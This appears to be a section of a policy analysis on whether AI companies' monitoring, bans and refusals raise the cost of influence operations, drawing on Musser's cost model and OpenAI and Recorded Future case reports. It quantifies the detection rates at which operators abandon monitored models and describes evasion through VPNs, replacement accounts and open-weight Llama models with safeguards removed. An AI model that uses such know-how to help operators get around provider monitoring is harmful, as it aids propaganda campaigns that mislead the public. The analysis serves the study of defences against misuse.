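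Companies also monitor how customers use their models, with automated systems or spot checks, and ban accounts they catch misusing them. Many requests fall into what OpenAI calls a "gray zone", because someone who asks for a translation or a change to a website could be a propagandist or an ordinary customer. The company therefore looks for patterns of behaviour rather than judging each request separately.

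Regional blocks are easy to get around. OpenAI doesn't offer its models in Russia or China, but it found that the Russians who promoted the Burke Institute used VPNs, which hide a user's location, to reach them. Data Center Bandwagon's operators did the same from China.

### Adding monitoring to the cost of a post

Musser assumes that every output has the same probability, λ, of leading to detection, and that each detection costs the operator an amount P. The operator then opens a new account and carries on. Musser guesses, "perhaps generously", that this takes half an hour to two hours of a worker's time. At the midpoints of 1.25 hours and $5.47 an hour, P is $6.84. The cost of a reviewed post becomes:

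cost with a monitored model = (w / (αL) + IC + Pλ) / p

The company can detect an operator from discarded outputs as well as posted ones, so the monitoring cost is also divided by the usable rate. At a usable rate of 0.75, the operator must generate 13.3 million outputs to get ten million posts. If the company detects one output in 1,000, the operator loses about 13,300 accounts and spends $91,000 replacing them.

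| Chance of detection per output | Cost of detections per post | Total cost per post |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1 cents | 9.5 cents |
| 0.1% | 0.9 cents | 10.3 cents |
| 1% | 9.1 cents | 18.6 cents |
| 3% | 27.4 cents | 36.8 cents |
| 10% | 91.2 cents | $1.01 |

At the midpoints of Musser's ranges, a post written by hand costs about 36 cents, so an operator with no other model would give up on this one at a detection rate of about 3 percent, or one output in 34. Across the full ranges, that threshold averages 4 percent, with an interval of 0.9 to 12 percent. Musser concludes that detection rates below 0.1 percent have little effect, rates between 0.1 and 1 percent raise costs noticeably, and somewhere between 1 and 10 percent the operator goes back to writing by hand.

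The paper doesn't estimate companies' actual detection rates. A constant rate is also a simplification, since companies often ban groups of linked accounts at once and may recognise a returning operator sooner.

### When the operator can download another model

Suppose a hosted model has a usable rate of p₁ and an open-weight model has a lower rate, p₂. Nobody can ban the operator from a model that runs on the operator's own machines. If inference costs the same for both, the hosted model is cheaper when:

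(w / (αL) + IC + Pλ) / p₁ < (w / (αL) + IC) / p₂

Multiplying both sides by p₁ and then subtracting w/(αL) + IC gives:

Pλ < (w / (αL) + IC) × (p₁ − p₂) / p₂

The left side is the expected cost of detection per output. The right side is what the operator saves per output because the hosted model produces fewer unusable ones.

Suppose the usable rate is 0.75 for the hosted model and 0.70 for the open-weight one. Generating and reviewing an output costs 7.08 cents at the midpoints, so the right side is 7.08 × (0.75 − 0.70) / 0.70, or about 0.51 cents. Dividing by $6.84 gives a detection rate of 0.07 percent, or one output in 1,350. Above this rate, the open-weight model is cheaper. The Kenyan operator who had Claude write tweets in batches of 50 would produce 1,350 tweets in 27 batches. Without an open-weight model, the company would have to detect about 40 times as many outputs to make the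 operator return to writing by hand.

The option of switching to an open-weight model also limits how much monitoring can cost the operator. A usable post costs 9.4 cents with the hosted model when it is unmonitored and 10.1 cents with the open-weight model, so monitoring can add at most about 0.67 cents a post, or $67,000 over ten million posts. Without the open-weight model, the limit would be $2.7 million.

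Musser reports a much higher limit for the same usable rates: $740,000 on average, with an interval of $44,000 to $3 million. These figures don't fit the paper's formula, which gives about $96,000 when averaged over Musser's ranges and at most $930,000. Elsewhere, Musser puts the limit at under $250,000 when the open-weight model is 90 percent as good as the hosted one. That gap is wider than the one between 0.70 and 0.75, so its limit should be the higher of the two. The $740,000 figure is probably a mistake, and correcting it strengthens Musser's conclusion that monitoring imposes little cost when a decent open-weight model is available.

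Refusals can have the same effect as bans. If the hosted model refused one request in ten, its usable rate would fall from 0.75 to 0.675, and the open-weight model would be cheaper even if the company never banned anyone.

### The gap in late 2026

The best open-weight models are still somewhat behind the best hosted ones, but the relevant measure here is how often each writes a usable comment. If a hosted model's comments were usable 95 percent of the time and an open-weight model's 93 percent, the operator would switch to the open-weight model once about one output in 4,500 was detected, so monitoring could cost the operator at most $16,000 over ten million posts. If the open-weight model's comments were usable only 80 percent of the time, perhaps because it handled the language badly, the limit would be about $140,000.

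Prices have also moved in favour of open-weight models. Musser's condition assumes equal inference costs, but in the earlier example an output cost 0.56 cents with GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.03 cents with DeepSeek V4 Flash. If 75% of Astra's outputs and 70% of DeepSeek's were usable, a reviewed post would cost 8.9 cents with Astra and 8.7 cents with DeepSeek, before any monitoring. About 76% of Astra's outputs would have to be usable to match DeepSeek's cost. DeepSeek's advantage would disappear if the operator replaced Astra with one of the cheaper hosted models.

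Monitoring makes a bigger difference to operators who don't review their posts. If one output in 1,350 is detected, monitoring adds half a cent to the cost of each post, about 17 times what DeepSeek charges to write one. These operators save the most by automating and have the strongest financial reason to stop using a monitored model.

### The campaign ChatGPT refused to plan

In mid-October 2025, the Chinese law enforcement user asked ChatGPT to help plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. According to OpenAI, the user proposed spreading hostile comments about her, accusing her of far-right sympathies, and stirring up anger over living costs and American tariffs. The user also proposed using fake email accounts to pose as foreign residents and send complaints to Japanese politicians. ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan.

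At the end of the month the user came back with a status report to polish. It described a campaign with five of the original plan's six themes, omitting only a proposal to spread positive comments about Inner Mongolia. OpenAI found the report's unusual hashtag on several sites, in posts from accounts mostly created in late October. None of the posts seemed to come from OpenAI's models. Four of the five cartoons posted by one account were labeled as AI-generated, so the operators apparently had access to another image generator.

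The refusal made headlines, including Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). It delayed the campaign by two weeks at most and perhaps not at all, since nobody outside the operation knows when the campaign was due to start. The refusal probably isn't why the campaign reached almost nobody, since similar campaigns that ChatGPT had helped to write also reached almost nobody.

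The user kept using ChatGPT for paperwork, which is how OpenAI learned that the campaign had gone ahead. If OpenAI had banned the account right after the first request, it might never have found out. Companies therefore must choose between stopping an operator quickly and watching long enough to find the rest of the operation.

### Operators who came back or moved elsewhere

OpenAI first exposed "Stop News", a Russian operation apparently run by a marketing company, in October 2024. A year later, OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reported that the operation had returned, using many of the same methods and websites posing as the same news outlets in Africa and Britain.

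The operators generated far fewer images than before. This is consistent with a finding by VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, that the use of AI-generated images had "fallen drastically" since Meta and OpenAI published their reports. The operators now had ChatGPT write video scripts, translate them into French and draft instructions for other companies' video generators. Some of the videos featured an AI-generated newsreader.

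The operation's main X account had 172 followers in August 2025, and its most popular post had been shared four times. One TikTok video got 63,300 views, but another got 87. OpenAI lowered the operation's rating from Category 3 to Category 2 on the Breakout Scale because researchers had discovered that its supposed partnerships with British websites were probably fictional, and that the operators had exploited security flaws to add material to those sites. The operation may therefore never have deserved the higher rating, and the downgrade is not evidence that the ban reduced its reach.

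Other operators move to a different company. In 2024 OpenAI banned an operation it called "A2Z", and later linked it to the people behind the influence-for-hire service that Anthropic caught using Claude in 2025. OpenAI could make the connection because Anthropic had published details of the case. In June 2025 OpenAI also listed Storm-2035 as a returning influence operation.

CopyCop, the Russian network connected to DC Weekly, is the clearest case of an operator moving to private models. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) found signs that the network was very likely using OpenAI's models. More than 90 articles on one site still contained the instruction to rewrite them with a conservative slant against the French government. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) reports that by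 2025 the network was probably running two modified versions of Meta's Llama 3, with the safeguards removed, on its own machines. Russian military intelligence reportedly helped pay for the equipment.

The network chose a small version of Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. It was far less capable than the best hosted models of 2025, but the network still set up at least 300 websites that year and added Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili to its languages. Most of the text didn't need to be good. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's own invented stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 only republished rewritten news.

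The timing fits Musser's prediction that operators will switch to open-weight models, but Recorded Future doesn't say that bans or refusals caused the move. The operators may have wanted secrecy or feared that sanctions would cut them off. They had already chosen open-source software over a Western service such as Google Analytics to count their visitors.

### What AI companies see and what they miss

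Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules, including scams and hacking as well as influence operations. We can't tell from this number how well bans work, because the company sees a banned operator's account go quiet whether the operator has given up or switched to a private model.

Most of the operators that AI companies catch use the companies' own products and take few precautions. Suppose that 50 operations are careless and 50 are careful. All the careless ones use a model hosted by an AI company, which catches 30 of them. Only ten of the careful ones use a hosted model, and the company catches two. Careless operations would then make up 30 of the 32 exposed, or 94 percent. The low engagement and obvious mistakes in many published cases may therefore be weak evidence about the operations that nobody has caught.

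An AI company sees only part of an operation's work through an account it bans. Operators may also use private models, as the Chinese law enforcement user described, or have people do the writing, as Dark Clark did. Banned accounts can reveal a great deal about how an operation works, but they are a poor guide to how much of its writing AI does.

Many details come from operators' own reports of their success, written for managers or clients. OpenAI sometimes finds posts that match these reports, as it did with the campaign against Takaichi. It can't easily check claims about private messages, complaints filed with platforms or police visits to people's homes. Operators have reason to exaggerate, though some of these claims may be true.

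### The case for bans

An AI company can see evidence that a social media platform can't. In the Burke Institute case, OpenAI began by investigating AI-generated posts and found the whole front organisation. Dark Clark's paperwork also helped OpenAI work out who was running the supposed research centre. Platforms and other AI companies can use such information to find accounts that the first company would never see.

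A detection costs an operator far more than $6.84 if a platform then removes the operator's accounts. Replacing fifty established accounts at $157 each, the median price on public marketplaces, would cost $7,850. An operator who expected to lose them with every detection would switch to the open-weight model in the earlier example even if only one output in 1.6 million were detected. This cost falls mainly on careless operators, because careful ones can switch before they are detected.

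Musser argues that refusals and monitoring are most useful against propagandists who are slow to change their tools, and that a failed attempt to use a language model might put some of them off the technology altogether. Many propagandists do seem slow to change. In June 2026, OpenAI was still reporting Chinese operators who used ChatGPT despite the free alternatives.

Small operators also have less reason to set up a private model. In one of Musser's examples, an operator can spend $600 adapting an open-weight model to perform as well as a hosted model whose provider detects one output in 1,000. The private model becomes cheaper only after about 130,000 outputs. An operator making 5,000 posts with the hosted model could expect about six detections, costing $40, so it would be cheaper to keep opening new accounts. In 2026 the same operator could rent an open-weight model from another company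 with almost no set-up cost, though that company could also monitor and ban the operator.
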